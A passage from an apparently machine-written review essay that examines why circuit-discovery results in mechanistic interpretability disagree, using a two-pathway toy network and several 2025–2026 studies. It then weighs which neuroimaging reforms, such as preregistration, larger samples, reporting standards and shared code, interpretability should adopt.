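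This negative result is more convincing because Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that the test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule.

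A second task, matching a verb to its subject, gave similar results, although one of the five models showed a small advantage for the original band. The study doesn't rule out specialization at a finer level, such as at particular token positions or in features within a component.

Mahale compared different kinds of circuits from Bayat Makou and colleagues, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and one threshold per model, and except in the smallest model, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and kept circuits that performed close to chance. The choice of method can greatly affect how much accuracy a circuit recovers. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a faster method, EAP-IG, at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of accuracy in the four larger models.

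How researchers score a circuit can hide such failures. A lenient test keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, while a strict one keeps only the selected connections. The shared core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test, so two analysts could disagree about whether the same circuit works.

### Variation from new prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) had already argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is an estimate whose variance researchers should measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the study found the scores used to select connections vary greatly between inputs, and their own repeated extractions are consistent with this. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band.

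Mahale's table does not isolate the effect of new prompts, so it does not contradict this, even though using the same sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Pairs that used the same sample could still differ in the other six choices, which is enough to make most of them disagree. A researcher could isolate the effect by holding those six choices fixed and changing only the sample. Mahale's statements are also so coarse that a circuit could replace most of its connections and still be described as "late layers, sparse".

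Researchers can reduce this kind of variation by extracting several circuits and keeping the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in all but the smallest model, keeping connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only those present in all five. The resulting circuit is more trustworthy than any single extraction, but it still depends on one discovery method.

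### Consistent circuits that are not specific to a task

Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a circuit can also be consistent because it contains parts the model needs for everything. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of parts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and separately for individual neurons.

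To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they ablated it and measured how much accuracy on that task dropped. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits instead.

| With the EAP-IG method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

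The component circuits were highly consistent but hardly specific to each task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Two analysts who both found these blocks would agree but learn little about how the model adds numbers. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second discovery method, RelP. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In this comparison, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

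### Which disagreements are real

A disagreement about mechanism requires two circuits that both perform the task well and make different predictions about the model. Many of Mahale's pairs don't meet this standard, because one circuit is far larger than the other or because a circuit barely performs the task. Most of the differences Bayat Makou and colleagues found don't meet it either, because the connections they tested helped all the conditions about equally.

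The low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP is harder to classify. The two methods might select different parts of one large mechanism, or one might be better at finding the parts that matter. A researcher could ablate the parts that only one method selected and check whether the damage matches the prediction based on that circuit. For Mahale's circuits, a researcher could similarly keep only those above a fixed accuracy, compare circuits of similar size, and recalculate the flip rate. If these circuits still gave conflicting results about early and late layers, the researcher could then ablate each group of layers and compare the effects with both predictions.

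### Two pathways that do the same job

Even accurate circuits with no sampling error can disagree. Suppose a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, both copy X, and the output is

Y = A or B,

which is 1 if either component is 1. Y therefore always equals X. A researcher tests a circuit by setting the components outside it to 0 and checking whether the output is still correct.

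Either component alone makes Y equal to X, so three circuits pass with a perfect fit: A alone, B alone, and both together. Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that works, which rules out the circuit with both components but leaves a tie between A and B. No reasonable rule can break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability. Here it arises because either pathway would be enough on its own. The remedy is to ask for more predictions. Each circuit implies a rule for Y, and the researcher can compare the three rules with the network while setting one component to 0:

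| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 1, A set to 0 | X = 1, B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of Y = A | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Prediction of Y = B | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Prediction of Y = A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions in bold are wrong. Only "A or B" survives, which is the explanation that the preference for small circuits had ruled out.

More data would not have helped, because new prompts only repeat the first two columns, where all three rules are correct. The rules' error is exactly zero for any number of prompts, so a stricter accuracy threshold can't separate them. A stricter limit on size results in the same tie.

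The ablation method does matter. If the researcher sets missing components to 1 instead of 0, the circuit with only A gives Y = 1 even when X = 0, so it fails. The circuit with only B fails for the same reason, and only the circuit with both passes. An analyst who ablates with 0 and another who ablates with 1 would therefore report different circuits for the same network, though neither made a calculation error.

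The problem also occurs in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every possible circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that this search found many circuits with zero error and several interpretations of each, and that the number grew dramatically with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even when the circuits had to be accurate and as small as possible.

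### Where the comparison with brain imaging breaks down

Much of the disagreement among the 70 fMRI teams was about effects close to a threshold. Each hypothesis was that activity in a region was related to a feature of the gambles, so scanning more people would reduce the noise and should bring careful teams closer to agreement. Combining the teams' maps already produced a clearer answer.

Combining analysts' circuits doesn't settle the two-pathway case. If half the analysts report A and half report B, adding more analysts won't change the split. A rule that keeps components found by more than half of the analysts would keep neither, although the network uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, which here would mean naming all three circuits until an intervention rules some out.

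Interpretability researchers can carry out such an intervention, but they may not know in advance which one they need. Suppose A, B and C are all copies of X, and Y = A or B or C. Setting one component to 0 at a time is no longer enough to rule out the incorrect rule "A or B", which fails only when the researcher sets both A and B to 0. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher might have to choose among 10,296 pairs or 487,344 groups of three.

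Switching components on can be quicker. When X = 0, setting C to 1 changes the output to 1, which "A or B" does not predict. But if the network computes Y = A and B and C, switching on one component has no effect, while switching one off changes the output. A researcher who doesn't know how the pathways combine should therefore test each component in both directions.

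## Which of neuroimaging's reforms interpretability has adopted and should adopt

After public failures, neuroimagers adopted better tests and changed how they plan, report and share studies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability can draw on the same reforms. Some of these reforms require far fewer resources for neural networks than for brain imaging, but others are harder to verify.

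### Preregistration and registered reports

Researchers preregister a study by putting their hypotheses and analysis plan in a dated record before seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also assess the plan before data collection, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the results whatever they are.

Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever analysis gives the result they want. *A Practical Guide for Improving Transparency and Reproducibility in Neuroimaging Research* recommends it because neuroimagers have so many analyses to choose from and often choose after seeing the data. Registered reports also reduce publication bias, since a null result can no longer prevent publication.

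The best evidence that these reforms help comes from psychology. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes three comparisons of preregistered and ordinary publications. Positive results were less common in the preregistered publications each time: 64% versus 79%, 48% versus 66%, and, when only registered reports were counted as preregistered, 44% versus 96%. Researchers chose whether to preregister, so they may have done so for riskier hypotheses. But 96% is too high to be a fair record of all the tests psychologists ran. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, only about 80% of results would be positive.

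Registered reports don't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 reviewers rated them higher than other papers on rigour and no different on novelty or creativity.

Neuroimagers have partly adopted both practices. Paret, Unverhau and colleagues (2021) surveyed 283 fMRI researchers for *Survey on Open Science Practices in Functional Neuroimaging*. According to *Reproducible brain PET data analysis*, 57.6% of the respondents had preregistered a study and 14.1% had written a registered report. Only 55% of those who had preregistered a study were willing to preregister their next one. The respondents probably favoured open science more than most of their colleagues, so the true rates may be lower.

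A preregistered plan is useful only if the paper discloses departures from it. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four preregistered papers, 28% of its sample, had either followed their plans or disclosed every change. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models withhold medical information, shows how disclosure helps. It includes a table that compares each registered analysis with the one it ran. The plan was to exclude empty answers, but the study scored them as serious omissions. According to the table, the test for withholding information would have been significant under the original plan for five of the six models, but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

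### Preregistered studies of neural networks

Several interpretability studies from 2026 describe their hypotheses as preregistered, but they differ in what a reader can check:

| Study | Record of the plan |
|---|---|
| Mahale, circuit discovery | Dated and tagged version in a public code repository |
| *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, automated descriptions of neurons | File that the researchers intend to release with their code |
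| *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarity between models | List in the paper of every prediction and its outcome |
| Li and colleagues, attention heads as brain regions | Statement in the paper |

Mahale has the clearest public record. Mahale's plan included two abstracts, one for each possible direction of the results, and a separate log records the date of each deviation and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. But a repository is weaker evidence than an independent registry because its owner can rewrite its history.

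*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that its researchers added outcomes to the file without editing the decision rules, and recorded one main outcome as "not resolved". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes the predictions that failed. For a clear trend that missed its threshold, it reports both the failed test and the size of the trend. Li and colleagues state that they set their hypotheses before collecting any data from Llama. All three accounts are useful, but readers have to trust the researchers about the dates.

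Research on the behaviour of language models offers stronger examples of preregistration. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) has a plan dated 9 May 2026 on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. In the plan, the researchers disclose that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. By contrast, *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) calls files with local timestamps "pre-registered" and states that no outside registry holds them. *TypedCSIP* (2026) describes preregistration as still uncommon in language-processing research.

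In interpretability, a registration date is weaker evidence than in neuroimaging that the plan came before the experiment. An fMRI researcher has to recruit people and book a scanner, which makes it hard to run the study secretly before registering it. An interpretability researcher can download an open model, run the experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterward.

Researchers can reduce this problem by making the data depend on something that doesn't exist until after registration. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) describes a plan that the researchers sealed with outside timestamps before generating the random assignment for their experiment. The plan included the sentence they would publish under each possible verdict, and the results did not support their prediction. An interpretability researcher could use a public random number, drawn after registration,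 to select the test prompts from a large pool. This would stop the researcher from picking favourable prompts, although they could still rehearse on the whole pool.

For most interpretability studies, a short plan in a public registry is enough. Registered reports better suit expensive experiments, such as training several models from scratch, because reviewers could correct the design before the researchers spend the money.

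### Larger samples

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. In *Power failure* (2013), Button and colleagues argued that power in neuroscience was very low, with a median of 21% across 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses. For neuroimaging, the median was 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*.

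Low power makes even the significant results less believable. *Questionable Research Practices* gives the formula for the share of significant results that reflect real effects:

share = power × R / (power × R + α),

where α is the significance threshold and R is the number of real effects tested for every null one. If one tested effect in five is real, R is 0.25. With α = 0.05, the share is 80% when power is 80%, 51% when power is 21%, and 29% when power is 8%.

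*Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the 730 studies and found that a single median was misleading, because power varied widely between fields and was extremely low in meta-analyses that had found no effect. If an effect doesn't exist, adding participants cannot give a study of it high power.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three data sets with about 50,000 people in total to test how reliably studies can link differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. The largest correlation that replicated in new people was 0.16, and only 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06. With 25 people, about the median sample size in neuroimaging, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation was ±0.52, so two studies could easily reach opposite conclusions.

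Larger samples raised the share of significant correlations that replicated, from about 5% with fewer than 500 people to 25% with 1,964. Detecting the strongest 1% of correlations with 80% power would require 2,200 people without correction for multiple comparisons and 9,500 with it.

These numbers don't apply to all of neuroimaging. Marek and colleagues note that lesions, interventions and comparisons within the same person have larger effects. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining many brain regions can also succeed with fewer people. An ablation experiment is an intervention, so interpretability researchers shouldn't copy a rule that requires thousands of cases.

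Neuroimaging has followed this reform unevenly. A few consortia have scanned thousands of people, but the median study in the public OpenNeuro archive had 23 participants in September 2021. In the symmetry recordings that Makin and colleagues released, 15 of 40 differences between conditions fell short of 80% power. Detecting a difference of half a microvolt would require 38 participants, but their median experiment had 24.

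### What sample size means for a neural network

In an interpretability study, the sample may consist of prompts, training runs or whole families of models. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of an ablation in R training runs and gives each run n different prompts. If effects vary between runs with variance σ²_run, and between prompts with variance σ²_prompt, the average has a variance of

σ²_run/R + σ²_prompt/(R × n).

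More prompts reduce only the second term. If σ_run is 0.1 and σ_prompt is 1, the standard errors are:

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.05 |

Nine runs with 900 prompts in total give a more precise estimate than one run with 10,000. A researcher with only one run also cannot estimate σ_run.

A few runs can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a mechanism appears in every one of R runs, the 95% lower limit on how often it appears in such runs is 0.05^(1/R). The limit is 5% for one run, 55% for five and 72% for nine. A researcher would need to find the mechanism in 29 out of 29 runs to show that it appears at least 90% of the time.

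*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, used five training seeds as its sample for one preregistered test. With five pairs, the test's smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. The test can pass the 0.05 threshold only if all five seeds agree.

Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analyses still use one model, and often one checkpoint. They also point out that averaging over seeds is a choice about what to explain, because it treats the details of each run as noise.

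Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding the same mechanism again. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence: components may do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar geometry in the weights. Matching attention heads by number is a poor test, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay the same across training and model sizes even when different components carry it out.

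These samples differ greatly in cost. Marek and colleagues put scanning at about $1,000 an hour. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* used up to 800 questions from each benchmark, and its computing cost less than $5 in total. Researchers therefore have little excuse for testing a language model on 16 prompts, but a second training run of a large model can cost as much as the first.

A reasonable standard would require every study to use enough new prompts, and studies that make general claims about training to use several training runs. Researchers can often use existing runs, such as the Pythia seeds that Trott analysed. Those models have at most 410 million parameters, so a researcher studying a much larger model may have to limit the claim to that model. It also helps to state which sources of variation an interval covers. *From Plato to Aristotle* explains that its intervals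 account for the choice of 17 vision models but not for the single draw of 1,024 inputs.

### Reporting standards

The COBIDAS guidelines list what a neuroimaging paper should report, from how the researchers acquired the images to how they corrected for multiple comparisons. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a scientific society, commissioned them so that readers could judge and repeat a study.

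Evidence that neuroimagers follow such standards is mixed. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* gives reporting rates of 77% to 85% for COBIDAS items in 160 fMRI papers. Without a comparison with earlier papers, these rates don't show how much the guidelines improved reporting. *Do You Match What I Match?* reviewed more than 20 years of experiments with one emotional face-matching task. Its researchers had planned to score papers against an earlier set of fMRI guidelines, but reporting was too inconsistent for them to extract the information systematically. They also had to abandon their main analysis, of how the task's design affects brain activity, because the experiments varied too much.

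Interpretability has proposals for a similar standard. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, suggest a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, then develop the lessons into guidelines. Their first examples are broad:

| Problem | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fails on other data | Test it on altered prompts and held-out distributions |
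| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples, and report failures |
| Nobody has run a sanity check | Repeat the method on null baselines |
| The evidence is only correlational | Use ablation or patching |

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform doesn't have an active community yet. They also warn that a paper could pass a checklist and give a false sense of rigour. For example, a researcher could satisfy "Repeat the method on null baselines" with shuffled labels when the claim requires a randomly initialized network.

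Interpretability researchers should now adopt a short reporting standard that requires information without prescribing one analysis. They would report the exact model and checkpoint, how they chose the prompts, every layer and method they tried, the ablation value, the null model and the unit of replication. These details take minutes to record and would expose many of the errors described in earlier sections.

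### Shared data, code and pipelines

Shared data let other researchers check a result or combine it with new evidence. Neuroimagers created the Brain Imaging Data Structure, a common format for organizing files, so that one program can read scans from many laboratories. Marek and colleagues could measure replication rates only because large consortia had released their data, and *Cluster failure* used public scans to expose errors in widely used software.

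The same case shows the risk of standard pipelines. They remove accidental differences between analysts, but an error in a popular program affects everyone who uses it. Agreement between laboratories that use the same program is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

Interpretability has an advantage here because many models are public. Anyone with the weights, code and prompts can regenerate the activations, so researchers often don't need to store enormous activation files. Researchers also share software. Li and colleagues, for example, built their attention-head analysis on TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing a model's internal activity. But shared code can still fail. In Mahale's study, a discovery objective crashed on the standard task of the library that supplied it. Mahale left the bug in place because the library was part of what the study was testing,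 and reported that the results were missing.

MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has public leaderboards for comparing interpretability methods. Such benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose tests that favour their own methods. The benchmarks still need random baselines and confidence intervals, or the top score may reflect chance.

Researchers should release runnable code, fixed model versions, prompts and the results of failed searches. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of a closed model unless its developer gives them access to its activations, but the developer could let an outside team run the final tests.

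### Several teams studying one model

Having many teams analyse the same data reveals variation that a single team's paper does not show. But it takes a lot of work and does not remove the disagreement it finds. The 70-team fMRI study is therefore a better model for occasional audits than for a routine requirement.

Interpretability has had at least one unplanned comparison of this kind. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025, another team found that both were partly correct but that their results could not be compared directly because of the methods used. A planned comparison would have revealed the disagreement sooner and recorded which methodological choices caused it.

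Mahale's multiverse is a less laborious alternative, because one researcher can automate it. Mahale also turns it into a rule for regulatory documents, which requires the most common conclusion to account for at least 1 − α of all defensible analyses, where α is the tolerance. In the circuit results, the most common conclusion accounted for 41%, far below the 80% required by the loosest tolerance. However, a company could pass by adding many similar analyses that favour its preferred conclusion. Mahale requires a citation for every option, which limits this but doesn't prevent it.

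In a multi-team study of a neural network, the organizers could also ask each team to predict the results of interventions that nobody has run, then run those interventions, which was not possible in the fMRI study. They could then judge the teams' explanations by the accuracy of the predictions instead of by popularity. Such a study would be worth the effort for methods that many researchers use, or for evidence that a regulator plans to rely on.

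### The reporting steps proposed by Méloux and colleagues

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that should predict the network's answers to a set of questions. A question might be "What will the output be if this head is switched off?" The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. They recommend six steps:

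1. **Define the task.** Specify the behaviour, the prompts, the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. **Report the remaining error.** If even the best explanation has a large error, the chosen kind of explanation is inadequate.
3. **Check whether the explanation is unique.** If several fit equally well, report all of them.
4. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Repeat the analysis with resampled prompts, other seeds or other reasonable settings.
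5. **Compare with null models.** Choose nulls that could produce the result without the claimed mechanism.
6. **State the scope.** Specify whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which alternatives remain.

Suppose a circuit correctly predicts the effect of 180 out of 200 independent interventions. Its error is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. If a different circuit has the same error, the paper should present both circuits. If circuits found in random networks have errors of about 12%, the original result is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

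These steps make a researcher's choice of questions visible, but they don't stop the researcher from choosing questions that favour a particular explanation. Asking fewer questions can't make an exact explanation unique, because every explanation that answers the full set correctly also answers the smaller set correctly.

Méloux and colleagues argue that the steps need not require much computation. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining, and resampling can reuse stored activations. This argument is convincing for probes but less convincing for sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, where a proper null repeats the whole method. Using 20 random networks would require 20 new autoencoders or circuit searches. Researchers could begin with a smaller model, or use fewer nulls and report how far the real result lies outside the range of the null results.

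### Objections to statistical reform

Some researchers argue that interpretability needs better methods more than better statistics. Hu and colleagues give this view some support, because many of the problems they discuss concern what an experiment can reveal. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a passing deficit. Both effects are real. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so a smaller p-value would not reveal the region's role. Researchers still need fair tests to tell whether a new method is better, so improvements in methods and statistics depend on each other.

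Others say that explanations should be judged by their usefulness. If changing an internal direction makes a model more honest, they consider the explanation successful. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. A practical test also needs a baseline, since a random direction or a simple instruction might work equally well. The objection is right about narrow engineering claims. A company that claims only that an intervention reduces false answers needs good evidence from new prompts, but doesn't need to prove that it has found the model's unique mechanism for honesty.

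A third objection is that strict rules would discourage exploration. Méloux and colleagues agree that their framework isn't meant for work that generates hypotheses. But the rules should apply once a researcher presents a hypothesis as a finding. Testing it on a language model may require only new prompts and a few minutes of computing, so calling the work exploratory is a weak excuse for leaving it untested. Exploratory results can still be worth publishing if the paper labels them clearly. *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, an fMRI study, made an exploratory analysis its main one after registration, and disclosed and explained the change.

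Finally, rules could slow a young field or entrench bad habits. Lan and colleagues accept that a new field benefits from freedom, but think interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting minimal standards, in the form of guidelines that researchers can challenge and revise. The history of saliency maps supports allowing revision, because a widely used check gave different results on different images. This is a reason not to make any one null model compulsory, but it doesn't justify omitting null models.

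### Recommendations

Reforms are most urgent when they require few resources and prevent common errors. Reforms that require many resources make sense when a claim is broad or when people will rely on it for safety or regulation.

| Reform | Problem it addresses | State of adoption | Recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test prompts | Inflated effects after selection | Some careful examples in interpretability | Require for confirmatory claims, because new prompts are cheap |
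| Suitable null models | Results that appear without the claimed mechanism | Growing in interpretability, but often incomplete | Require, with the null matched to the claim; use fewer repeats where the method is costly |
| Preregistration | Choosing analyses after seeing results | Common but far from universal in fMRI; a few interpretability studies, with records of varying quality | Use a public registry for confirmatory studies, and draw test data after registration |
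| Registered reports | Publication bias and poor designs | 14% of surveyed fMRI researchers had written one | Use for expensive training experiments, where early review can prevent waste |
| More training runs | Treating one model as evidence about all models | Most circuit studies use one model | Require for general claims where runs exist; otherwise narrow the claim |
| Reporting standards | Hidden choices and results that others can't compare | Established but unevenly followed in neuroimaging; proposals in interpretability | Adopt a short list now and revise it, because recording choices costs little |
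| Shared code, prompts and failed results | Errors that nobody else can check | Common tools and open models exist; closed models limit access | Require for open models; arrange outside tests for closed ones |
| Multi-team or multiverse studies | Conclusions that depend on the analyst | Rare in neuroimaging; a large automated example in interpretability | Reserve for influential methods and high-stakes claims, because they take more work |
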